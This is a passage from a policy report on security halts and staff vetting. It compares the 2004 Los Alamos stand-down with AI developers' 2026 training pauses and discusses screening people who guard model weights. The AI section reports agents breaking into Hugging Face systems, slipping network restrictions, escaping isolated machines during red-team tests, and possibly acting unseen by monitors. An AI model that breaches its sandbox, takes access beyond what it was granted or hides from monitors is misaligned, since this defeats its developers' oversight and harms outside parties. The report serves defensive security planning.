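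Managers could grant an activity a "level 0" exception to the shutdown if it was critical to the laboratory's mission or necessary to keep the site safe and secure. The activity could then continue under special NNSA oversight, but it still had to pass the review for its ordinary risk level. One exception let the laboratory ship a nuclear fuel assembly to France. Officials said missing the shipment would have delayed a project by several years and added $1 billion to its cost. Another exception let an employee stay in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. The laboratory's supercomputers also kept running for scientists at Livermore and elsewhere, while Los Alamos's own scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September.

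Work returned in stages:

- By 31 July 2004, managers had cleared 75% of level 1 activities, and by 18 August all of them.
- By 25 October, they had cleared 83% of level 2 activities and 21% of level 3.
- By 16 December, they had cleared all of level 2 and 47% of level 3.
- On 27 January 2005, the last of the vaults for removable media received approval to reopen.
- By 3 February, 78% of level 3 activities had approval.
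- On 27 May, the stand-down officially ended.

In the summer of 2004, a laboratory spokesman said the laboratory could be fully running in October at the earliest. The last stages took seven months longer, partly because some hazardous work that had continued under exceptions did not receive full approval until May 2005.

The reviews found 430 problems that teams had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait, so about one in eight was urgent. These figures combine safety and security problems, so a missing guard rail and an unlocked safe would each count as one. We therefore can't tell from the total how many opportunities to steal secrets the laboratory removed. But the total does suggest that ordinary inspections had missed many problems, or had reported them and nobody had acted.

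### Why there are two estimates of the cost

The laboratory put the cost of the halt at $121 million. The NNSA estimated it at $370 million, which it described as an upper limit. They differed mainly over how to count people who had partly returned to work.

For each of its roughly 375 units with separate accounts, the laboratory multiplied the daily labour cost by the share of work that managers thought was still halted. The NNSA could not verify those shares, so it counted a unit's entire labour cost until every activity had restarted. GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary unit that had a labour cost of $10,000 a day and spent 40% of its time on level 1 work, 50% on level 2 and 10% on level 3.

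| What has restarted | Daily cost of the halt, laboratory's method | Daily cost of the halt, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Level 1 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Everything | $0 | $0 |

The laboratory and the NNSA also disagreed about how to count the cost of support services, such as management and administration. The laboratory counted these services only while they were halted. But a personnel office that reopened in August was still partly supporting scientists who could not do their normal work until January. The NNSA added $154 million for this kind of support. If the laboratory had included it under its own method, its estimate would have been about $155 million.

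Neither figure is accurate, because for the first five months nobody recorded how staff spent their time. Some scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers or caught up on other work, which had some value. The laboratory left out of its estimate the time of the review board's 15 members, who spent at least four months on the restart. Neither estimate included the later work on the 3,047 less urgent problems or the unknown future cost of delayed programmes, although NNSA officials thought their figure was high enough to cover both.

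On 30 July 2004, two weeks after the halt began, the NNSA told the laboratory to track the halt's costs. The laboratory's finance chief objected that this would need more than 4,000 new accounting codes, and that training staff to use them would slow the restart. In December the NNSA asked employees to correct their time records from October onwards. The laboratory replied that this would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and would probably not produce a better cost figure. It created the codes in January 2005, after most of the work had restarted.

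The government paid nearly all of the cost of the halt. The contract allowed the University of California to stop work over serious safety or security concerns and claim its reasonable costs, and the NNSA accepted that the length of the halt was reasonable. In April 2005 the NNSA proposed to refuse only $14.3 million ($8 million in staff costs for the first two days and $6.3 million in subcontractors' claims and similar items). That was 12% of the laboratory's estimate of the total cost, or 4% of the NNSA's, and the two sides were still negotiating over it in November. The NNSA also cut the university's fee. The wider halt to work with removable media cost the department's other sites a reported $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore, though most sites estimated their costs rather than recording them.

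### Delays and recovery

Nuclear weapons work suffered most, because much of it was in the highest risk level. A design review for the refurbished W76 warhead took place three months late, in May 2005. The laboratory had to fit a year's production of plutonium cores for the W88 warhead into ten months. Completion of an X-ray machine for testing weapon designs slipped six months, to March 2008.

Other institutions lost time too. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Every warhead needs these generators, and they wear out. A project to dismantle plutonium cores cost an extra $14 million. Los Alamos cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it. It also flew home researchers who had come to use its high-strength magnets.

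Almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to programme managers, and the nuclear weapons programme had changed only one major delivery date. It had kept the others partly by dropping less important tests and giving scientists less time to study the results, which would have made an unexpected result harder to deal with. GAO reported that the test results so far had matched predictions.

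The evidence that behaviour improved is weaker. Between the start of the halt and November 2005, the laboratory reported at least three serious safety incidents in which staff had not followed procedures. One employee who inhaled acid fumes in June 2005 did not tell managers for seven weeks, despite going to hospital. Classified documents were found in a private home in October 2006, also after the halt. The halt gave staff time to reduce the number of disks and reorganise their storage, but no evidence shows that ten months of reviews made staff more careful.

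### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then examined the remaining jobs one by one. Several more halts followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

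| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra work, August | Early evidence that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Astra training and tests that did not meet new security requirements | Varied by job; many had not restarted by 18 August | Each job had to move to an environment that met the requirements |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, announced in August | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | No published threshold; staff strengthened and tested the research environments and extended monitoring |
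| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August | The same | One run | Until 28 August | More evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | An agent in training got around network restrictions on 20 September | Training, testing and other use with tools | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Proof that the fault was fixed, and further attempts to break out |
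| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Models reached outside systems during wrongly configured security tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | None reported |

The August halts were partial. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stressed that its changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, so that work was delayed least. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

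The September halt was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said the pause would last until staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI said little at first about how long that would take or which models were covered. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and restart as fast as possible.

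OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company's count of "11 days", quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, appears to start with the incident on 20 September. The broader pause began after the incident, so it probably lasted less than 11 days.

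After the incident, OpenAI looked for other flaws by setting teams of agents to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated machines and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that almost every service with a remaining outside connection had such a weakness. The company repaired the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access. It did not restart the run in which the incident happened.

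Outsiders have confirmed little of this. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. At Los Alamos, by contrast, a federal official had to approve every restart at the two higher risk levels.

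Less is known about Anthropic's halt. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. At Los Alamos, people whose normal work had stopped similarly spent their time on the reviews.

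### What the pauses did for the security of weights

Most of these halts followed unauthorised actions by AI agents, and the Astra halt followed evidence about what a model might be able to do. None followed a known theft of weights, but cutting training off from the internet would also make such a theft harder.

Stopping work does little by itself to protect model weights. Copies stay on disks and servers when training stops, and a thief who already has access may keep it. According to 北京商报, the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's service for other companies' software, so the models that customers used were still running on connected servers. A halt improves security only if people use the time to find copies, close connections and remove access.

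A company also has to be able to stop work quickly. In August OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. On 20 September the alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报. But an automatic stop failed, and NDTV Profit reported that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert. In that time, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied more than half of a 2-terabyte model.

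### Who pays for stopping

The government was paying for the halt at Los Alamos, and others would soon bid for the university's contract, so the university had more to fear from another scandal than from a long stoppage. Nanos warned staff that one more careless employee could make the university lose the laboratory. The people ordering the halt therefore had little to lose by stopping work across the whole site, which may help explain why it covered so much low-risk work.

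A private developer has the opposite incentive, because it bears the cost itself and may fall behind rivals. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varied widely. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they affected the pace of its internal development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

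In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if only the most careful company stops. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest, which is also when it will be most tempted to neglect security.

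Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both paused some work that summer. Companies will evidently accept a halt of a few weeks, at least after an embarrassing incident. There is less reason to expect them to accept one as long as Los Alamos's, which lasted ten months. Two weeks is roughly a quarter of the time between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, while ten months is five times the full interval.

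The companies' revenue can make a research halt look more expensive than it is. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), cited one source for the figure of more than $65 billion a year, which is projected from recent sales. That is about $178 million a day, or $2.5 billion over two weeks. Anthropic would lose that much only if it stopped serving all customers, which a research halt does not require.

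A halt costs the company the salaries and computers it pays for while work is stopped, plus whatever it loses by releasing its next model late. As a hypothetical example, if a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day, releasing it two weeks late would cost $280 million in sales, about a ninth of the revenue for the same period. Some of those sales might only be delayed, but customers who moved to a rival might not return. The company could reduce the loss by using the idle computers for security tests or for serving customers.

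### Planning a halt before it is needed

Los Alamos worked out its risk levels, restart rules and accounting after work had stopped. An AI developer could settle all three before any halt. It could use the same risk levels, with the strictest conditions for work that involves the model weights.

| Level | Work | What must happen before it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Serving released models, watching for intruders, investigating the incident | Work continues under extra monitoring, and security staff review it during the halt |
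| 1 | Office work, and research that does not use the weights | Managers check what each person can reach; most of this work need not stop at all |
| 2 | Experiments that send questions to a model through a restricted connection | The team fixes its urgent faults, and security staff test the connection |
| 3 | Training, copying or moving weights, and running agents that can execute code | Staff account for every copy, replace passwords and keys, and close the route that set off the halt; an independent team then tries and fails to get data out |

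The exemption for customer service needs a limit, because a company under commercial pressure will want to exempt whatever earns money, even if the thief is using the servers that answer customers. The security chief should be able to withdraw the exemption for particular servers, and the company should be ready to move customers to other servers or to an older model. Los Alamos set a useful precedent, because exempt work there still had to pass the ordinary review.

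Narrow levels would also make false alarms less disruptive. If a count of weight files did not match the records, the company could stop all copying for a day while staff checked whether a file was missing or someone had entered it twice. It would extend the halt only if they could not explain the difference. Employees may report a discrepancy sooner if doing so would at first delay one team for a day rather than the whole company for months.

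Restart conditions should describe facts that someone else can check, which Richardson's "real progress" does not. OpenAI has moved towards written evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release. The company's conditions for restoring internet access are vaguer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained which improvements would justify restoring it.

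These reviews mainly concern how models behave. To protect weights, a developer would have to add conditions about copies, keys and outgoing connections. It should also have someone outside the company confirm the most important repairs, since the executives who decide that work is safe to restart also lose money while it is stopped.

Accounting is the easiest part of a halt to prepare. GAO reports that in March 2006 the NNSA told Los Alamos and six other contractor-run sites to use separate codes for the direct and indirect costs of any future halt. A developer needs codes for staff time, idle computers and repairs, so managers can see which parts of a halt are expensive and whether a narrower halt would have been enough. If a government compensated companies for halting work, it would need the same records to check their claims.

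Short, narrow halts would work well at private developers because they already control their own computers and staff. A company could set up the codes within days and agree on the levels and restart conditions within a few weeks. It should then test the automatic stop regularly and practise a one-day halt with a single team. Arranging an outside check would probably take a few months. Halts lasting many months are unlikely to work without government action, either a rule that makes rivals stop under the same conditions or public money to cover part of the loss.

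## Screening staff: clearances, polygraphs and private background checks

Some people have to keep their access even when most work stops, and a thief among them could get past many of the controls on disks and networks. The weapons laboratories used security clearances to decide whom to trust, and after 1999 the Department of Energy added lie-detector tests. A private developer can copy the clearance questionnaire and interviews, but it cannot search government files on an applicant, and federal law bars it from using lie detectors in hiring.

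### How a laboratory clearance works

According to RAND, a scientist can get a clearance only if a federal agency sponsors her and her official duties require classified information. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government guide to vetting, explains that the agency decides how thoroughly to investigate by judging how much damage someone in the job could do. The Q clearance, which laboratory staff need for nuclear weapons data, requires the most thorough of the standard investigations.

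1. The scientist fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. She lists her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests and drug use. A deliberate lie is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.
2. Investigators compare her answers with FBI and other government records, court files and credit reports. They interview her and people who know her, such as former colleagues and neighbours.
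3. Department officials weigh the results against national guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money troubles and dishonesty. A debt that she has declared and is repaying may count for little, while one she hid may count for a lot.
4. If officials intend to refuse the clearance or take it away, they give her their reasons in writing, as far as secrecy allows. She can bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing before an administrative judge, and can appeal against the decision.
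5. Officials keep reviewing her for as long as she holds the clearance. They used to reinvestigate Q holders every five years, and now also run automated checks of criminal and financial records. She has to report certain events herself, such as an arrest.

Investigators are good at finding problems that leave a record, such as unpaid debts, convictions and undeclared business abroad. Foreign intelligence services look for the same weaknesses when they choose whom to bribe or blackmail. The clearance form also gives some protection, because it is harder to blackmail someone over a secret she has already told the government.

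The process is much weaker against someone with a clean record who believes in a cause, or who changes after the investigation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had passed British security checks while giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Wen Ho Lee held a Q clearance when he copied his files. These failures do not show that clearances are useless, because nobody can count the thefts that clearances prevented by keeping applicants out.

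### Lie detectors at the laboratories

A polygraph records signs of stress such as heart rate and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Richardson's plan of November 1998 included polygraph tests, and in October 1999 Congress required them by law for staff in the most sensitive programmes. The department used a format called the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which also covered leaks of secrets and unauthorised foreign contacts.

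Scientists at the laboratories objected, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence. Their report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), distinguished investigating an incident from screening a workforce. An employee knows whether he took a particular file home yesterday. But if an examiner asks whether he has ever revealed a secret, an honest employee may worry about a careless remark from years ago, and his worry may look like a lie.

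The council estimated polygraph accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Only four came close to screening, by following the incident with general questions. The council concluded that, in people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs could tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It judged that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower. It also thought most of the relevant studies were too weak to have won funding from the main federal science agencies.

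### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an accurate test struggles to find something very rare. Let *p* be the share of examinees who are spies, *s* the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* the share of loyal employees who fail it. Then:

share of failures who are spies = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, so *p* is 0.001. It assumed a test more accurate than research suggested was likely. An examiner can set a strict threshold, which fails many people, or a lenient one, which fails few.

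| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Total failures | 1,606 | 41 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

With the strict threshold, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so two spies pass and only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If each of the 1,606 people who failed needed 40 hours of further investigation, the work would take about 64,000 hours, enough to occupy 32 investigators for a year.

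The lenient threshold is far more accurate overall, classifying more than 99.5% of people correctly, but it lets eight of the ten spies pass. Their managers may trust them more afterwards. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions, and judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

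The council found that polygraphs had some uses, because people who believe the test works may confess or decide not to apply for the job. It advised agencies that kept the test to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment. It also worried that spies might be trained to control their responses, and that truthful members of stigmatised groups might react like liars. The second worry was uncomfortable for laboratories that had just been through a dispute over racial profiling. The department first proposed to keep its programme much as it was, but a 2006 rule ended polygraph screening for most staff unless there was a specific cause.

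The same arithmetic applies to any check on a trustworthy workforce, including a private background check or a computer program that scores employees for risk. Even if a developer tested only 200 people who could reach its weights, and one of them was a thief, about 32 loyal employees would fail at the strict threshold, and the thief would have an 80% chance of failing. The company could manage to check 33 people, but it would need a better way to tell which one was guilty, and the National Research Council pointed out that no more accurate follow-up test existed for the polygraph.

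### What the law lets a private employer do

The federal government can investigate a clearance applicant in ways a private employer cannot. Several laws limit what an American company may ask, buy or act on.

| Law | Main restriction | Exception that could matter to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 | Most private employers may not ask applicants or staff to take a lie-detector test, or punish them for refusing | An employer investigating a specific loss, such as industrial espionage, may ask an employee who had access and whom it reasonably suspects |
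| Fair Credit Reporting Act | An employer that buys a background report must tell the person and get written consent, and must provide a copy before rejecting someone because of it | Looser rules apply to outside investigations of suspected misconduct |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | An employer may not discriminate by race, religion, sex or national origin | An employer may turn away someone who has not met a national security requirement set under a statute or executive order |
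| Americans with Disabilities Act | An employer may not ask about health before it makes a job offer | After an offer, it may ask if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job |
| California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act | An employer that uses an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the person request the report | None for jobs with access to advanced AI |

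A second exception in the polygraph law, for national security, lets the federal government test employees of certain defence and nuclear weapons contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The government could therefore test some staff at a developer with a Defense Department contract, though the company still could not test them itself. Because few employees are likely to be spies, the developer would lose little by forgoing this testing.

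The California law affects most frontier developers, because most are headquartered there. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes Senate Judiciary Committee testimony by Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage. Lyons said the law could prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. His concern is reasonable where informants and secret sources are involved, but a candidate who never sees the report cannot correct errors in it, such as an investigator confusing her with someone of the same name.

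A company can still lawfully verify degrees and past jobs, search court records, call references and interview the candidate at length. California restricts the use of credit reports in hiring but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover people who handle model weights. Using in-house investigators would avoid some of the rules on background reports bought from outside firms. Discrimination law would still apply, so the company needs to ask everyone in the same job the same questions, whatever their surname or birthplace.

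Nevo proposes that two federal agencies, one responsible for cybersecurity and one for personnel vetting, develop a screening process for AI staff that also lets companies hire efficiently. Nevo accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission licenses civilian nuclear power stations, most of which belong to private companies. Before someone can enter the sensitive parts of a station unescorted, the operator must check their identity, employment, credit and character, send their fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check, and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors afterwards watch for worrying changes in their behaviour.

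This is a closer precedent for an AI company than a Q clearance, because the employer makes the decision and the worker need not handle classified information. It also shows how a statute helps a company. The operator gets access to FBI records and can cite a legal duty if a rejected worker complains. But the nuclear rules mainly guard against sabotage and the theft of radioactive material. An investigation that can identify a violent or unstable worker may miss a patient engineer who seems cooperative but takes foreign money.

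### The SL5 draft's private clearance

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a private imitation of the clearance system. A company would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on how close the job brings someone to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The company would review the levels every year.

| Level | Screening | Obligations |
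|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Give notice of travel; accept that sensitive actions need two people's approval |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Interviews as for SenL-4 | Follow special procedures for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

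Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and the company would check the answers against sources it can lawfully use. It would screen people again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if they moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring turned up a concern. The laboratories' traditional reinvestigations were five years apart. More frequent screening gives the company more chances to notice new debts or a new foreign business, but each check would still be shallow.

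Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough for SL5. A company cannot ask an intelligence agency whether a referee is a known spy, and an applicant who lies to it faces dismissal rather than prosecution for lying to the government. To compensate, the draft requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of whom must hold SenL-5. If each of two custodians had a 1% chance of being corrupt, and the chances were independent, both would be corrupt in one pair in 10,000. The real protection is weaker, because a foreign service that recruited one custodian would try to recruit a colleague too.

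The forms could also create a new risk. If stolen, their details of thousands of researchers' debts, relatives and past drug use would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. Hackers have already taken 22 million clearance files from the US government, and a company that struggles to protect its model weights may also struggle to protect its personnel records. A company could reduce the risk by asking staff in ordinary jobs for less information, keeping the forms off its main network and deleting answers once it has checked them.

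The draft's building rules would put many more people in the top level, SenL-5, than its name suggests. Anyone without SenL-5, including a SenL-4 researcher, would need a SenL-5 escort the whole time they were in a hardened room, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Every terminal on the protected research network would be inside such a room. If researchers work on that network every day, the company would have to give most of them SenL-5 or employ many escorts. Neither fits well with having a few carefully chosen custodians, so a later draft should probably separate permission to enter a research room from authority over the weights.

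State law may also limit what developers can do. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a developer there could require a former custodian to keep its secrets but could rarely stop her from joining a rival. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle how to screen foreign staff and overseas offices to an equal standard.

### Three routes to government help

A developer can already get some of its staff cleared by taking classified government work. The company must first obtain a facility clearance, a government decision that it can be trusted with classified information. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a particular need. Officials examine who owns and influences the company, and its senior managers must also be cleared individually. The company can then put forward employees who need classified information for the contract.

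Government clearances are an awkward way for a developer to protect its weights. A company's weights are not normally classified, so protecting them does not justify clearing an engineer. When an engineer is cleared for a defence contract, the company benefits from knowing that officials found no disqualifying problem, but it could not lawfully invent a need for classified access to get free background checks. Foreign investors may also complicate the facility clearance. Clearances are better suited to a separate team that adapts models for the government than to the main research staff.

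The government could instead share information without granting anyone a clearance. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes as a form of voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, including help with vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive evidence to themselves and send the company only a recommendation about someone's access.

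If the government gave the company only a recommendation about an employee, the company would learn something it could not find out itself. But it would also be under pressure to reject anyone the government doubted, and that person would not get the written reasons and hearing that a laboratory scientist gets. Officials might be wrong, or might object to an employee's politics. Any such scheme should let the employee contest the recommendation before someone who can see the evidence. An adverse recommendation should be grounds for denying her access to the model weights, but not for dismissing her.

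A new law would be the most complete solution but also the slowest. Just Security proposes that Congress override the procedural parts of California's reporting law and similar state laws, but only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Congress could also add provisions from the nuclear law, such as access to FBI records. Without the narrow definition, companies would be tempted to label ordinary jobs sensitive and learn more about their staff than they need to.

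Security specialists seem to consider vetting useful but not urgent. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted for sensitive AI access as a priority for cooperation with government, but their experts did not rate it among the ten most important items.

### What developers do now

Companies have tightened their checks without any of this help. Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*, relaying a 2024 Financial Times report, said Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening of staff and recruits over fears of Chinese espionage. The investment firm Sequoia Capital had urged some companies it had invested in to do the same. The report gives no figures for how many people the companies screened or turned away.

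OpenAI also limited how many employees could access sensitive information and where they could discuss it, according to another Financial Times report, relayed in July 2025 by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Former staff doubted that the company had gone far enough. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with its practices said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects.

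In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they do not concern model weights. OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security programme was identifying and responding to risks.

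It is hard to say whether better screening would have prevented the alleged conduct. A form asking about foreign contacts might have revealed the relationship if it existed before he joined and he answered honestly. If the relationship began later, only rescreening, a duty to report contacts, or monitoring after hiring could have caught it. A duty to report would at least have given the company a simple rule violation to act on. Tighter limits on what the internal tool could retrieve would have helped in every case, regardless of the engineer's motives.

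### 200 hires a month

The main practical objection to clearances is delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer hires 200 people a month and each investigation takes eight months. After the first eight months, 1,600 people (200 × 8) would be waiting for clearance at any time.

| Who needs a full investigation | New cases a month | People waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Every new employee | 200 | 1,600 |
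| Half of them, if researchers need the top level to enter their workplace | 100 | 800 |
| The 5% who can reach the weights | 10 | 80 |

If a waiting employee cost the company $30,000 a month and could do nothing useful, 1,600 of them would cost $48 million a month and 80 would cost $2.4 million. In practice, most could start on other work. An engineer who will manage weight servers, for example, can spend several months on test systems that hold no valuable model. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls make up for the missing checks. This exception needs a strict limit, because a company in a hurry could leave people on provisional access for years.

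Rescreening adds an easily overlooked workload. A company that rescreened its 5,000 employees every 18 months would handle about 278 repeat cases a month, more than its new-hire cases. If it instead did thorough repeat checks only on 150 custodians, every 13 months, it would have about 12 a month. The basic checks for everyone else would have to be largely automatic.

Limiting access shortens the queue for screening and also reduces the number of potential thieves. If 2,000 people can copy the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them, the expected number of potential thieves is two. Screening that removed 80% of them would lower that number to 0.4, whereas cutting access to 100 people would lower it to 0.1. A foreign intelligence service would then concentrate on those 100 people. If its efforts made each of them five times as likely to be willing to steal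 the weights, the expected number would rise to 0.5, and screening them would bring it back down to 0.1. The company should therefore cut access first, then screen the people who still have it, because foreign services will focus on them.

This approach protects weights better than ideas, which RAND notes are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. If a company fully investigates only its weight custodians, most of the researchers who know those ideas will get lighter checks. The company may have to accept that, because fully investigating every researcher would bring back the long queue, and researchers who leave will still know the ideas however thoroughly they were investigated.

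### Whether vetting drives people away

Researchers have many alternatives to a job that requires them to list their debts, relatives and past drug use. According to Wilkins, Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI staff nine-figure signing bonuses during its 2025 hiring drive. A candidate with offers like that is unlikely to wait eight months for permission to start work. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled staff through polygraph screening, both those who wrongly failed and those who feared they would. Just Security warns that foreign researchers in particular may go elsewhere if American companies treat them all as suspects.

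Managers feel the same pressure. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. If he is right, a company that adopts slow vetting when its rivals do not will probably weaken it the first time a valued recruit threatens to join one of them. If a rule required the same vetting at all American developers, recruits could not avoid it by joining another American company.

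The objection that vetting would drive researchers away is strong if a company investigates its whole workforce, but much weaker if it investigates only a few dozen custodians of the model weights. Most custodians would do infrastructure and security work, where background checks are already common, and the company could pay them extra for accepting the restrictions. Researchers who disliked the questions could keep their jobs and run their experiments through a system that prevents them from copying the weights. Nobody has published figures on how many AI researchers would refuse a job over vetting, so a company should record how many candidates withdraw and why. It might find that they object far more to the delay than to the questions.

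Just Security recommends scaling checks to each employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about their ties to particular countries. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something closer to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing review. This is more practical than requiring everyone to complete the draft standard's long form, and the company would hold fewer staff secrets that could leak.

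Private developers can therefore adopt only part of the laboratories' screening. They can check people more thoroughly the more access they have, interview custodians and repeat the checks. These measures should expose careless liars and some people under financial or foreign pressure. Developers lack the government records that clearance investigations depend on, and they should not try to evade the polygraph law. A company could list everyone who can reach its weights and remove unnecessary access within weeks, then screen the remaining custodians in two or three months. Arranging regular checks against government files would probably take a year or more, because agencies would need staff, rules for sharing information and a way to hear appeals. Special employment rules for AI jobs would require an act of Congress.

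## Restrictions on foreign nationals

Besides running background checks on individuals, the weapons laboratories treated people differently based on their citizenship. They first required checks on visitors from certain countries and later barred some of them altogether. An AI developer that copied these rules would be applying them to its own staff, because many of its researchers come from abroad.

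### Visitors, assignees and sensitive countries

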